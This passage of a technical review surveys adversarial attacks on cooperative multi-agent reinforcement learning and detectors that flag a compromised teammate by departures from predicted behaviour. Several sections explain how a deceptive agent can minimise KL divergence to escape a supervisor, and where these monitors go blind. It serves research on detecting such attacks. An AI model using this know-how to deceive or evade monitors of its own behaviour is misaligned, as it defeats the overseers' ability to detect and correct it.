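mutual information = H(teammate's next action) − H(teammate's next action, given the compromised agent's action)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and both terms also take the current state and the teammates' current actions as given. The adversary can increase the difference between the terms without harming the team. If it adapts its actions to what the teammate was going to do anyway, those actions predict the teammate's behaviour well without changing it, so the second term shrinks and the mutual information rises.

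Li and colleagues dropped the second term. They also replaced the first, which rewards any increase in uncertainty, with a reward for bringing the teammate's expected behaviour close to a target action. A separate reinforcement learning agent, which they call the targeted adversarial oracle, learns by trial and error which targets would hurt the team most. The adversary trains on

r = harm to the team + λ × closeness of teammates' expected actions to their targets

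where λ sets the weight of the second part. The oracle sees the full state but works only during training. Once deployed, the adversary relies on its own observations, and at no stage does it need the teammates' network parameters.

In a StarCraft battle of ten marines against eleven, the attack sent some teammates north while others went straight east towards the enemy. The team arrived in two groups, and the first faced the entire enemy force alone. The marines also spread their fire over several enemies instead of concentrating on one, so they failed to eliminate enemy units and took heavier fire. Moving north or shooting at a particular enemy is not an obvious blunder for any one marine, but these choices were ruinous in combination.

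The attack did more harm than the rival methods in 10 of 12 simulated tasks, six in StarCraft and six in Multi-Agent MuJoCo, where agents control the joints of a simulated body. When Li and colleagues put the second entropy term back, the attack did worse on one MuJoCo task than an earlier method that didn't measure influence.

They also tested the attack on ten small wheeled robots that had learned in simulation to gather in one place, running each method ten times. Under the rival attacks, the compromised robot moved away while the others gathered as usual. Under their attack, one healthy robot left the group to join the compromised one. The difference in the adversary's reward was statistically significant, but the extra harm in the example they show was one misled robot out of nine. Misled teammates also make detection harder, since an observer may see several agents behaving oddly when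 only one is compromised.

### Making agents perceive different situations

An adversary can disrupt cooperation by altering what agents observe, without choosing any harmful action. Andam and colleagues give the example of two agents that must intercept a moving target together. If they perceive the target in different places, they will fail to coordinate even though both policies work as trained.

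Their Misalign attack uses the fact that agents in the same situation tend to receive related observations. The adversary first records observations and trains a network f to predict each agent's observation oᵢ from those of the others, o₋ᵢ. It then searches for small changes, of at most ε per feature, that make the prediction error as large as possible:

error = average over agents of ‖f(o₋ᵢ) − oᵢ‖²

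Recordings from 1,000 time steps were enough for an effective attack. An adversary that cannot read the observations can use the Hadamard attack, which adds a different fixed pattern of +ε and −ε to each agent's features. The patterns are at right angles to one another, so they shift the agents' perceptions in unrelated directions.

Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on 22 tasks from level-based foraging, StarCraft and a simulated warehouse in which robots fetch shelves. They compared them with an attack that imitates the agents' policies and so needs a record of the agents' actions as well as their observations. In 6 of the 10 foraging tasks, one or both of the new attacks did at least as much harm as the imitation attack. In two StarCraft scenarios, Misalign did nearly as much harm as an attack with full access to the policies. The Hadamard attack was less consistent, and in three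 StarCraft scenarios it did little better than random noise.

Delay can be harmful even if the team eventually finishes. In foraging, Misalign lengthened episodes by up to 285%, which in a real system would use more energy and computing time. That figure comes from the largest perturbation tested, and a few small perturbations shortened episodes by up to 9.7%.

The main experiments perturb every agent's observations, so these results do not translate directly to a team with one compromised agent. When Andam and colleagues attacked only some of the agents, Misalign remained strong as long as it targeted at least half of the team. They also used the prediction network to select targets for the Hadamard attack, choosing the agents whose observations were easiest to predict from the others'. In one foraging task with three agents, selecting two targets this way instead of at random increased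 the loss of reward by up to 58 percentage points. Selecting a single target this way added less than 4 points.

### Divergence as an attack objective

Some attacks maximise divergence itself. *CIVA* (2026) describes an older example, the maximum action deviation attack on a single agent. For an observation o, the adversary looks for a small perturbation δ that maximises

KL(π(· | o) ‖ π(· | o + δ))

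The first distribution is the agent's normal policy, and the second is the same policy's output given the altered observation. The adversary repeatedly moves every pixel a small step in whichever direction increases the divergence, and cuts back any change that exceeds the limit.

In *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that an attack on one sampled action may achieve little when the agent can choose a neighbouring action that works almost as well, such as a slightly different steering angle. Their attack instead pushes the agent's whole action distribution away from the normal one, using Bhattacharyya distance rather than KL divergence to measure the difference. On three simulated driving tasks, it cut the average reward from 26.0 to 20.0, from 42.1 to 33.4 and from 9.1 to 5.4.

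Duan and colleagues report that their attack caused a loss of reward that was on average 18.67% greater than under the best rival attack. The advantages on the individual tasks were about 6.5%, 4.8% and 44.7%, so most of the average comes from the last, in which the car has to activate buttons. On that task, they also compared measures of divergence and found that the attack did more harm using Bhattacharyya distance than using KL. Either measure should work because a well-trained policy puts most of its probability on good actions, so a large shift usually moves probability towards worse ones.

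Both attacks measure departure from the agent's own policy, not from its teammates' predictions. Two of the team attacks come closer to using the teammates' point of view. The attack by Liu and colleagues that seeks the greatest change in teammates' responses maximises

Σ KL(teammates' actions after the normal action ‖ teammates' actions after the substitute), summed over the steps

This is the change in what the teammates do, not the departure from what they expected. Misalign maximises a departure from predictions, but these are predictions of observations, made by the adversary's own network.

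A limited search found no published attack that maximises divergence from teammates' predictions of the compromised agent's actions. There is also little work on adversaries in ad hoc teamwork, where agents work with partners they have never met and so have particular reason to model them. In 2022, Fujimoto and colleagues knew of only one earlier paper on the subject.

### Why divergence is not damage

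An adversary that maximised divergence from its teammates' predictions might do no harm. Suppose two robots are carrying a crate down a ramp, and the one at the back cannot see whether they have reached the bottom. It predicts that its partner will keep holding the crate with probability 0.69, let go with probability 0.30, or flash a lamp while holding on with probability 0.01. If an adversary makes the partner take one of these actions for certain, KL(actual‖predicted) is minus the logarithm of that action's predicted probability. The divergence is therefore largest when the partner flashes the lamp, even though it is still holding the crate.

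| Action | Predicted probability | Divergence | Effect if the crate is still on the ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep holding | 0.69 | 0.4 nats | none |
| Let go | 0.30 | 1.2 nats | the crate falls |
| Flash the lamp | 0.01 | 4.6 nats | none |

The adversary with the greatest divergence flashes the lamp, while the one that aims to do damage drops the crate, with about a quarter of the divergence. KL divergence depends only on the probabilities of the actions, while the damage depends on the reward and on how the action changes the state.

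The same is true of continuous actions. If a steering angle follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and an attack shifts its mean by d without changing σ, the divergence is d² / (2σ²). A shift of two degrees produces a divergence of 2 nats for a precise driver with a σ of one degree, but only 0.08 nats for an erratic driver with a σ of five degrees. Either car might stay in its lane or hit a wall, depending on the road.

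The experiments by Liu and colleagues provide weak evidence on this point. In physical deception, the attack that maximised the change in teammates' responses did less harm than random interference at every rate they tried. They blame errors in the adversary's learned model of the teammates, but the result also held when the adversary had the teammates' real policies. The attack trained to minimise team reward also did less harm than random interference, which should not happen if training has found the best policy for that goal. Poor training may therefore explain both results, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the shortfall came from choosing divergence as the objective.

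## How do teammates detect departures from predicted behaviour?

A teammate sees only the action a colleague takes at each step, not the probabilities behind it, so it cannot calculate the KL divergence of the colleague's behaviour directly. But it can check how probable each action was under its own prediction and keep a running average. Kazari and colleagues based their 2023 detector on this idea.

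### Predicting each teammate

Kazari and colleagues built the detector after the team had learned to cooperate. They held the agents' policies fixed, let the team play 20,000 normal episodes, and trained one neural network for every teammate that an agent watches. Agent i's network for agent j takes in agent i's own history, step by step, and outputs a probability for each action that j could take. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries a memory from one step to the next, so its predictions can draw on everything agent i has seen so far in the episode.

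Training adjusts the network to assign higher probability to the actions agent j actually took. It needs no examples of attacks, so the detector does not depend on a guess about the adversary's strategy. However, agent i must observe j's actions or infer them from what happened next.

The detector needs a score that it can compute for one action at a time and then average, because the predicted probabilities change at every step. Standard tests of whether data fit a distribution are of little use here. Pearson's chi-squared test, for example, compares the count of each outcome with a single set of probabilities.

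### The normality score

If pₜ is the predicted distribution at step t and aₜ is the action that the teammate took, the score for that step is

zₜ = ln(pₜ(aₜ) / highest probability in pₜ)

The normality score cₜ is the average of z over the last w steps, or over all steps so far if there have been fewer than w. Agent i raises the alarm as soon as

cₜ < β

where β is a threshold that can differ for each pair of agents. The score is never positive, and it is zero only if the teammate took the most probable action at every step in the window.

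Dividing by the highest probability adjusts the score for how confident the prediction was. If the network considers ten actions equally likely, each has a probability of 0.1. Taking any of them is no reason for suspicion and scores 0. If the network instead gives one action a probability of 0.9 and the teammate takes another with a probability of 0.1, the step scores −2.2.

In the three-action example, with predicted probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, action A scores 0, B scores −1.25 and C scores −1.95. An agent that plays A, C, A, B has a normality score of −0.80 after four steps.

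### What the score measures

Although the detector never computes a KL divergence, the divergence is one part of the score's expected value. Let P be the actual distribution and Q the predicted one. The expected score for one step is

Σ P(a) × ln(Q(a) / max Q) = Σ P(a) × ln Q(a) − ln(max Q)

Writing ln Q(a) as ln P(a) − ln(P(a) / Q(a)) splits the sum on the right into two familiar quantities:

expected score = −KL(P‖Q) − H(P) − ln(max Q)

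Here H(P) is the entropy of the actual behaviour. The last term depends only on the prediction. If the prediction is correct for a healthy agent, the expected score under normal behaviour is −H(Q) − ln(max Q), and an attack lowers it by

KL(P‖Q) + H(P) − H(Q)

The score therefore responds to divergence and to any change in how varied the agent's actions are. The table applies the formula to five kinds of behaviour.

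| Behaviour | Probabilities of A, B and C | KL(actual‖predicted) | Entropy | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0 | 0.802 | −0.445 |
| Extra Cs (the original attack) | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.161 | 1.030 | −0.834 |
| Extra Bs | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.109 | 0.943 | −0.696 |
| No Bs | 0.77, 0, 0.23 | 0.265 | 0.539 | −0.448 |
| Always A | 1, 0, 0 | 0.357 | 0 | 0 |

The original attack lowers the score by 0.389. Divergence accounts for only 0.161 of this, and the extra variety in the agent's actions accounts for the rest. The score has the advantage of not requiring the attack to be specified in advance. The attack with extra Bs also lowers it, whereas a likelihood test built for extra Cs would count that attack as evidence of normal behaviour.

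The drawback is that the score does not reflect some large departures. An agent that always plays A has the greatest divergence in the table and a perfect score, yet it could do harm. For example, a patrol robot might normally check the main corridor 70% of the time and two side corridors the rest of the time. An adversary could leave the side corridors unguarded by keeping the robot in the main corridor, and every move would still be the one its teammates thought most likely.

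A detector that also flagged unusually high scores would catch this robot, but not the agent that stops playing B. That agent's divergence is well above that of the original attack, but its expected score is almost exactly normal because its extra As offset its extra Cs.

The score cannot reveal a departure when the prediction is uniform. If a teammate considers five actions equally likely, every action scores 0. An agent that takes the same action every time would therefore always score 0, even though it diverges from the prediction by ln(5), or 1.6 nats, per step.

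### Results against attacks that ignore the detector

Kazari and colleagues tested the detector on two StarCraft maps, on predator-prey, and on a foraging task in which five agents collect four food items on an 8-by-8 grid. They used two attacks on one agent, and neither attack took the detector into account. One replaced the agent's actions with those of a policy trained to minimise the team's reward, and the other was Lin and colleagues' two-step attack on observations. The detector averaged the score over the episode so far, and they evaluated 400 episodes per attack. The table gives the AUC.

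| Attack | StarCraft 2s3z | StarCraft MMM | Predator-prey | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On actions | 1 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.979 |
| On observations | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.960 | 0.873 |

The near-perfect StarCraft results are less impressive because such attacks made a unit leave the battle and hide in the experiments by Lin and colleagues. A teammate hardly needs a fine-grained prediction to notice that. Attacks on observations may be harder to detect because the altered observation sometimes fails to produce the harmful action. When it fails, the agent behaves more normally and probably does less damage.

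Detection was also fast in StarCraft. On the MMM map, where an episode can last 150 steps, the detector caught both attacks in fewer than 10 steps on average, with a false positive rate close to zero. In predator-prey it took a larger share of the 25-step episode. Kazari and colleagues attribute the difference to the predicted probabilities. A StarCraft unit has more than ten actions, and the network gives some of them a very low probability. If the most likely action has a probability of 0.7 and the adversary plays one with a probability of 0.0001, that step scores −8.9, as much as playing B seven times in the three-action example. The hunters in predator-prey have only five actions, which look almost equally likely in the first few steps, so the early scores are close to zero whether or not there is an attack.

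When the attack began at a random step in the first half of the episode, the ROC curve hardly changed in predator-prey, because the opening steps contributed almost nothing to the average. On the MMM map the curve became considerably worse, and the average time to detection rose to around 20 steps for some attacks.

A late attack is harder to detect because the average still includes the normal steps before it. In the three-action example, if the attack begins after 40 normal steps, the average since the start of the episode takes another 40 steps to fall halfway from −0.445 to −0.834. An average over the last 25 steps reaches −0.834 after 25 steps of the attack.

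A shorter window discards past behaviour sooner but is noisier. On the MMM map, with the false positive rate held at 1%, detection was slow with short windows because the threshold had to be very low to avoid flagging a few unusual but harmless actions.

The rule for the start of an episode has a similar weakness, since the first average covers only one action. In the three-action example, a normal agent plays C on the first step in 10% of episodes, and its score is then −1.95, the lowest possible. Any threshold that can raise an alarm will flag those episodes, so the detector's false positive rate is either 0 or at least 10%. A detector that waited until step 25 and judged the average once would catch about 80% of attacks with 5% false positives. The problem is less serious when an attack scores far lower than normal behaviour ever does, as in StarCraft.

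### Continuous actions and a two-sided test

Robots and vehicles often choose a force or an angle from a continuous range. The 2023 detector can handle such actions only if it divides each range into intervals, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With three intervals per dimension, a five-dimensional action has 243 combinations and a nine-dimensional one has 19,683.

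Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list of probabilities with a multivariate normal distribution. For each step, the network outputs the teammate's expected action μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how far the action is likely to stray in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. This takes 20 outputs for a five-dimensional action and 54 for a nine-dimensional one. The score is again the logarithm of the predicted density at the action taken, relative to the highest density:

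z = −½ × (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

In one dimension, this is −(a − μ)² / (2σ²), so an action two standard deviations from the expected one scores −2.

If the teammate's actions follow the predicted distribution, the score has a mean of −d/2 and a variance of d/2 in every situation, where d is the number of dimensions. This gives the detector a fixed baseline, which the discrete score lacks because its mean under normal behaviour changes with each prediction.

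If an adversary shifts the average action but leaves the covariance unchanged, the entropy stays the same, so the expected score falls by exactly the KL divergence, KL(actual‖predicted).

With a fixed baseline, detection becomes a matter of noticing that an average has moved, the task for which statisticians designed the CUSUM rule. The 2025 detector runs two such sums, one for each direction. It first standardises the score:

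s = (z + d/2) / √(d/2)

It then updates both sums at every step:

- high = max(0, previous high + s − k)
- low = max(0, previous low − s − k)

The constant k stops small fluctuations from building up, and the detector raises an alarm when either sum passes its threshold. The low sum grows when the teammate's actions are too improbable, as in the 2023 detector, and the high sum grows when they are too predictable. For a robot with four-dimensional actions and k = 0.5, an adversary that always takes exactly the expected action has a score of 0 and a standardised score of 1.41. The high sum then rises by 0.91 per step and passes a threshold of 10 after 11 steps.

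Discrete detectors could use a similar two-sided test. A normal agent's expected score is −H(Q) − ln(max Q), which depends only on the prediction Q, so the detector could subtract it from the actual score at each step and add up the differences.

Kazari and colleagues compared the 2025 detector with the 2023 one on four simulated tasks. In Multiwalker, five two-legged robots carry a package. Tag is a predator-prey game with continuous actions. In World Comm, four agents pursue a fifth that can hide in forests. In Pistonball, ten pistons move a ball sideways. The attacks were a policy trained to minimise team reward, uniformly random actions, and small changes to the normal action in the direction that most reduces its estimated value. Each cell of the table gives the AUC of the 2025 detector, then that of the 2023 detector.

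| Task | Trained attack | Random actions | Small changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | 0.996 / 0.972 | 0.995 / 0.855 | 0.674 / 0.566 |
| Tag | 0.993 / 0.948 | 0.843 / 0.893 | 0.653 / 0.858 |
| World Comm | 0.995 / 0.821 | 0.677 / 0.713 | 0.884 / 0.913 |
| Pistonball | 0.999 / 0.758 | 0.997 / 0.970 | 0.581 / 0.554 |

The 2025 detector was better than the older one against the trained attack on every task, but in Tag and World Comm the older one did better against random actions and small changes. Kazari and colleagues suggest that a small change can push an action over the boundary between two intervals, so that the older detector counts it as a different action, while the new detector measures only a slight departure from the expected value.

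Their figures do not quite support their conclusion that only attacks with very limited impact can escape detection, even partially, because an adversary acting at random was both harmful and fairly hard to detect. In World Comm, random actions reduced the team's average reward from 37.6 to 30.4, two thirds of the loss from the trained attack, and the AUC was only 0.677. In Tag, random actions did about 90% as much harm as the trained attack, with an AUC of 0.843 compared with 0.993 for the trained attack.

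The assumption of a normal distribution fails when a teammate might do one of two quite different things, such as pass an obstacle on the left or on the right. The predicted average would then be to drive straight at the obstacle, and the detector would give that action the best possible score. Kazari and colleagues support the assumption by reporting that the average score in normal episodes was close to −d/2 on all four tasks (−2.010 instead of −2 in Multiwalker, for example). This is weak evidence because training fits the overall size of the covariance matrix to the data, so a well-fitted network will have an average score near −d/2 whatever the true shape of the distribution. Comparing the variance of the score with d/2 would be a better test.

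Modelling the covariances between the dimensions of an action improved the detection of random actions. When the network treated the dimensions as independent, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.53 in Tag and from 0.99 to 0.73 in Multiwalker. The dimensions of a normal agent's action are closely related, and random actions break that relationship even when each value looks ordinary by itself.

The CUSUM rule also helped detect random actions. Replacing it with a windowed average lowered the AUC against them to 0.68 in Multiwalker and 0.83 in Pistonball, but hardly changed the AUC against the trained attack. The comparison does not separate the benefit of testing in both directions from that of the way CUSUM accumulates evidence. Results also depended on k. In Multiwalker, the AUC against random actions was 0.99 with k = 0.5 but 0.55 with k = 1, and a team that has never seen an attack has no obvious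 way to choose between them.

The 2025 detector caught the trained attack in fewer than five steps on average, with a very low false positive rate. This average cannot be compared with the 2023 times because it excludes episodes in which the detector missed the attack, while the 2023 average includes them and counts the detection time as running to the end of the episode.

Watching the teammate's actions was far more effective than watching for their consequences. To watch for consequences, Kazari and colleagues adapted a single-agent method so that each healthy agent looked for anomalies in its own observations. This method reached an AUC of 0.61 in Multiwalker and 0.55 in Tag against the trained attack, and did no better than chance against random actions.

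### Comparing an agent's habits

A detector can also estimate the divergence itself, provided it doesn't predict what the agent should do in each situation. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Wang and colleagues, 2021) does this for a single agent that monitors its own actions while an adversary tampers with its observations. The paper's Action Distribution Divergence Detector, or AD³, uses patterns in the order of actions, such as how often "up" follows "down".

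AD³ first records 12 normal episodes and estimates the probability of each action given the one before it. It then runs another 24 normal episodes, computes the KL divergence between the probabilities in the episode so far and the learned ones, and sets a threshold at a high percentile of these values. In use, it updates the estimate at every step and raises an alarm if the divergence exceeds the threshold by enough within a set period.

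It ignores the first steps of each episode (400 in Pong) because an estimate from a few actions diverges from the learned habits by chance. For k possible actions and n observations, the estimated distribution diverges from the true one by about (k − 1) / (2n) nats on average. With three actions and ten observations, that is 0.1 nats, not much less than the 0.161 nats of the attack in the three-action example. Estimating habits takes even longer because each preceding action has its own distribution to learn.

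Tekgul and colleagues tested AD³ on three Atari games with three agents per game and five attacks, using ten episodes for each combination. In Pong, it detected every attack without a false alarm. In Freeway, results were perfect in 12 of 15 combinations, but in the worst case AD³ caught only half the attacks. These attacks changed few actions, as few as 20–30% in some episodes, and the divergence shrinks more than proportionally when fewer actions are changed. In Breakout, an attacked agent could lose within 112 steps, too soon for a reliable estimate. For one Breakout agent, 30% of the alarms were false against four of the attacks, and AD³ caught only 20% of episodes with the fifth. Tekgul and colleagues chose the detector's settings by their performance on attacks, so it might do worse against an unfamiliar one.

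Because AD³ measures divergence directly, it can in principle detect an agent that has become too predictable. But it ignores the situation, so it would miss a traffic light that changed in its usual rhythm at the wrong moments, and might flag a healthy light that held green for an ambulance convoy. Teammates could apply the same method to one another's visible actions. This would be necessary if an adversary controlled the agent outright, because it could switch off the agent's self-monitoring.

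### Robots that share out an area

Another approach keeps the prediction but omits the division by the highest probability. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel, 2025) applies it to a swarm of wheeled robots that spread out to watch an area. Each robot repeatedly announces its position and moves towards the best observation point in the part of the area that is closer to it than to any other robot. An adversary can exploit this by sending one robot to a place the adversary wants to control. The other robots then move away because they assume that place is covered.

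Wenger and colleagues trained a normalizing flow, a network that can represent probability distributions of almost any shape, to predict each robot's next movement from the positions of the others and the borders of the area. It can therefore represent the choice between left and right that defeats a single normal distribution. They trained it on 350 simulated deployments without attacks and compared three rules for flagging a robot:

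- any single movement has a probability density below a threshold;
- the number of such movements is too high to be a coincidence;
- the average logarithm of the density, over all the robot's movements so far, is below a threshold.

The single-movement rule caught many attacks but flagged too many healthy robots, since every movement is another chance to cross the threshold. Counting unusual movements flagged fewer healthy robots but missed "spoofing" robots, which drove to their targets while announcing false, normal-looking positions. The rest of the swarm saw only one strange jump, when a spoofing robot began to announce its true position. The average caught most of these robots because the logarithm gives great weight to a single very improbable movement.

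Using the average, the detector caught at least 80% of each type of compromised robot and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of healthy ones, over 1,000 simulated deployments per type. Results were similar but slightly worse in 206 deployments with real robots, although the network had trained only on simulations.

Detection failed for different reasons. In the smaller area available for the real robots, the spoofing robot's jump was sometimes too short to stand out. Other robots were detected at the start but then moved normally for long enough to bring the average back above the threshold, so the detector stopped flagging them. Often, their attacks had failed. For the more aggressive version of a robot that is drawn to its target only gradually, the detection rate was 88.3% overall and 96.1% when Wenger and colleagues excluded robots that never gained control of their target. The failures that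 are harder to fix involved robots that happened to start near their target. These robots could keep control of it with almost normal movements, so there was little divergence to detect.

Unlike the normality score, the average log-density is lower for a healthy robot when several movements are reasonable, because its expected value is −KL(P‖Q) − H(P). The threshold must be low enough to accommodate the least predictable healthy robots, which gives an adversary more room to deviate undetected when normal behaviour is easy to predict.

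### The cost of watching everyone

If every agent watches every other, a team of n agents needs n(n − 1) predictors, or 90 for a team of ten. The team needs fewer if agents can observe only their neighbours. In Pistonball, each piston watches only the pistons next to it, so a team of ten needs 18 predictors. Agents with similar observations can also share a single predictor for each teammate, which reduces the number to n. Kazari and colleagues found that sharing barely changed the AUC, and slightly improved it in some cases, probably because the shared network had more data to learn from.

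Retraining may be the greater burden. The predictors describe fixed policies, so updating one agent's policy can make every teammate's predictor for that agent outdated. The update can also change how the other agents respond, which makes the predictors for them outdated too. An outdated predictor makes a healthy agent look abnormal. Neither of the two papers by Kazari and colleagues tests detection after the policies change. When the team records new training data, it must also be sure that no agent is compromised, or the predictors will learn the attack as normal behaviour.

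The more pairs of teammates a team monitors, the more false alarms it will raise. Kazari and colleagues chose in advance which agent would be compromised and varied the thresholds that its teammates applied to it, but a real team would have to monitor every agent. If each of 90 pairs had a false positive rate of 1% per episode and they erred independently, the team would raise at least one false alarm in about 60% of normal episodes. Requiring two or more teammates to agree would reduce false alarms, as Kazari and colleagues suggest.

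Attacks are also rare, which adds to the problem. In Wenger and colleagues' test data, healthy robots outnumbered compromised ones by more than 50 to 1. At that ratio, if a detector catches 80% of compromised robots and flags 5% of healthy ones, roughly three of every four robots it flags are healthy.

The thresholds in these detectors come from trial runs, so very low false positive rates are hard to set reliably. The 2025 experiments used 500 normal episodes per task, so a false positive rate of 1% corresponds to only five episodes. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) provides a way to calculate the threshold instead. Its tests multiply non-negative quantities called e-values, whose expected value is at most 1 under normal behaviour. The likelihood ratio is one example. To keep the chance of any false alarm across m tests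 below α, however long they run, the detector raises an alarm only when one of the products reaches m/α.

Testing more pairs slows detection only modestly, because the detection time of an ideal likelihood test grows with the logarithm of the threshold. With a 1% limit, the threshold is 100 for one pair and 9,000 for 90 pairs. The logarithms are 4.6 and 9.1, so detecting an attack would take about twice as long with 90 pairs. Gauthier and colleagues also average over many possible sizes of deviation, so the user does not have to specify one in advance. Most of their paper is about whether players in a repeated game are in equilibrium, but they extend the method to check whether agents follow a specified policy. The guarantee applies to the specified policy, not to a teammate's learned and imperfect prediction of it.

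A team could monitor its own rewards instead of using predictors, but this is slow and does not identify the compromised agent. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on two agents that were still learning when the task changed. After the researchers altered the reward function, a detector that monitored a moving average of the rewards took about 104 episodes to react. It had raised about 300 false alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the change. A more cautious version raised about 11 false alarms but took 251 episodes to react. The same statistical test, applied to the raw rewards, raised no false alarms but missed the change in two of three runs.

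## What does a limit on divergence cost an attacker?

An adversary that expects to be watched can limit its divergence in advance, but the limit rules out some of the harm it could otherwise do. Researchers first worked out this trade-off for single agents and control systems, where one defender tries to detect a change.

### The exchange rate between harm and divergence

Write J for the defender's expected reward under attack and D for the KL divergence between normal and attacked behaviour. The adversary's problem is usually

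minimise J, subject to D ≤ ε

where ε is the cap in nats. Alternatively, the adversary can drop the cap and count divergence as a cost:

minimise J + λ × D

The multiplier λ sets how much harm the adversary requires for each extra nat of divergence. If λ is 5, the adversary diverges by another nat only if doing so reduces the defender's reward by more than five points. At λ = 0 it ignores detection, and as λ grows it stays closer to normal behaviour. Capping divergence and penalising it usually lead to the same attacks, because each cap has a matching λ, equal to the extra harm per nat that a slightly looser cap would allow. An adversary can also choose a fixed level of harm and minimise D.

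*Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019) applies that last approach to an agent that secretly departs from the policy its supervisor expects. In the paper's simplest example, the expected policy leads to a forbidden state one time in ten, by chance. An agent that goes there every time has a KL(actual‖expected) of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. An agent that goes there 20% of the time can still choose the expected action 89% of the time, and its divergence is only 0.04 nats.

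Suppose the supervisor loses 10 points for each visit to the forbidden state. The table then gives the least divergence needed for each level of harm, and the λ at which the adversary would choose that level.

| Chance of reaching the forbidden state | Extra loss | Divergence | λ (points per nat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (normal) | 0 | 0 | no limit |
| 20% | 1 point | 0.044 nats | 12.3 |
| 30% | 2 points | 0.154 nats | 7.4 |
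| 50% | 4 points | 0.511 nats | 4.6 |
| 90% | 8 points | 1.758 nats | 2.3 |
| 100% | 9 points | 2.303 nats | 0 |

The first point of harm requires 0.044 nats of divergence and the last requires 0.545, about twelve times as much. The first requires so little because divergence grows with the square of the departure from predicted behaviour when that departure is small. A cap of 0.5 nats, less than a quarter of the divergence the unlimited attack uses, therefore still allows almost half the harm.

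The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence also affects which attacks are possible. A finite cap on KL(attacked‖normal) rules out any behaviour the teammate never shows normally. A finite cap on KL(normal‖attacked) allows new behaviour, but the adversary can't completely eliminate anything the teammate normally does.

### Deceiving a supervisor

In the study by Karabag and colleagues, the supervisor sees where the agent goes but not which actions it chooses. In a noisy environment, the agent's deliberate steps can therefore look like chance. Karabag and colleagues tested this on a 20-by-20 grid, where a move goes in the chosen direction 70% of the time and in some other direction otherwise. The supervisor expects the agent to visit a yellow square and then a green one. The agent's goal is to reach a red square in at least 30% of runs, although the expected policy leads there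 in only 0.003%.

The least detectable policy for this goal has a divergence of 2.975 nats per run. It follows the expected route as far as the yellow square. There it tries to go right, into a region where the expected policy moves down, which is the direction the agent needs to go. Once in that region, the agent can follow the expected policy without adding any divergence, so its divergence comes from the few moves that get it there.

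The divergence an attack requires also depends on how predictable normal behaviour is. When Karabag and colleagues used a less restrictive expected policy, which led to the red square in 0.7% of runs, the minimum divergence fell to 0.899 nats. At a 5% false positive rate, this reduces the upper bound on the chance of detection in a single run from nearly 100% to 52%.

Most of this divergence comes from the outcome rather than the route. Even if the supervisor recorded only whether the agent reached the red square, a rate of 30% instead of 0.003% would give a divergence of 2.51 nats, and no choice of route can bring the total below that. With the less restrictive policy, the outcome accounts for 0.88 of the 0.899 nats.

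A supervisor can exploit this by choosing a policy that makes the forbidden outcome rare. In the simplest example, the supervisor can choose another permitted action that never leads to the forbidden state, so a single visit would expose the agent. Finding the supervisor's best policy is hard in general, but the agent's own problem is convex, so standard methods solve it efficiently.

Making the forbidden outcome as rare as possible is a good shortcut for the supervisor but not always the best choice. Karabag and colleagues give an example with two forbidden states, which the agent reaches 40% and 60% of the time. If the supervisor's policy reaches each of them 15% of the time, the agent must diverge from it by 1.22 nats. If the policy instead reaches them 32% and 8% of the time, the divergence rises to 1.30 nats, even though the policy reaches forbidden states more often, because the state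 that the agent reaches most is now rarer under the policy.

Some detectors are also easier to evade with policies other than the one that minimises KL divergence. Karabag and colleagues compared minimising KL divergence with keeping the expected number of times the agent takes each action close to normal. In one test, on a street map of part of San Francisco, the agent's goal was to pass a particular intersection on 90% of trips instead of the usual 28%. The alternative policies produced routes that were more probable under the expected policy than the KL-minimising routes.

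Karabag and colleagues count this in KL's favour, because the routes produced by minimising it resemble the rare batches of normal trips in which 90% happen to pass the intersection. But a detector based on low average log-probability, like the one for the robot swarm, would be more likely to flag the KL-minimising agent.

Shen and How (2019), in *Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a related model of deception to train a defender. An automated guard at a checkpoint has to work out whether an approaching opponent is neutral or hostile. The hostile opponent chooses the policy π that minimises

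KL(π‖goal-seeking policy) + λ × KL(π‖neutral policy)

where λ is the "level of deception". The solution is a weighted geometric average of the two policies. For example, a neutral opponent keeps approaching 10% of the time after the guard fires a flare. If a purely goal-seeking opponent would do so 90% of the time, a deceptive one does so 50% of the time with λ = 1 and 32% with λ = 2.

Shen and How trained the guard against many such opponents. The trained guard then recognised a different, hand-designed deceptive opponent more reliably than a guard that used a standard planning method. The standard guard followed a fixed rule that the opponent could exploit, while the trained guard acted partly at random. Shen and How modelled the trade-off but did not measure how much of its goal the opponent gives up for each nat of divergence.

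### Altering a controller's commands

In the attack that Russo and Proutiere study, the adversary sees the state and the controller's command, and can replace the command before it reaches the process. They measure detectability by the information rate, I, which is the average next-state divergence per step and determines the best detector's delay. Ideally, the adversary would minimise the controller's reward subject to I ≤ ε, but Russo and Proutiere consider this problem hard. The attack affects I by changing both how often each situation arises and what happens next in it. The harm and I may also weight time differently, because the harm counts early steps more heavily and I is a long-run average.

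The difficulty may be smaller than they suggest. Karabag and colleagues proved that a closely related problem, in which the agent's policy also has both effects, is convex. The same reasoning appears to apply here as long as harm and divergence are weighted over time in the same way.

Russo and Proutiere make the problem solvable by replacing I with an upper bound. If the possible next states have the same probabilities as the actions in the three-action example, a random substitution on one step in five has a true divergence of 0.0083 nats per step. The bound counts the full 0.161 nats for each substitution, which averages 0.032 nats per step.

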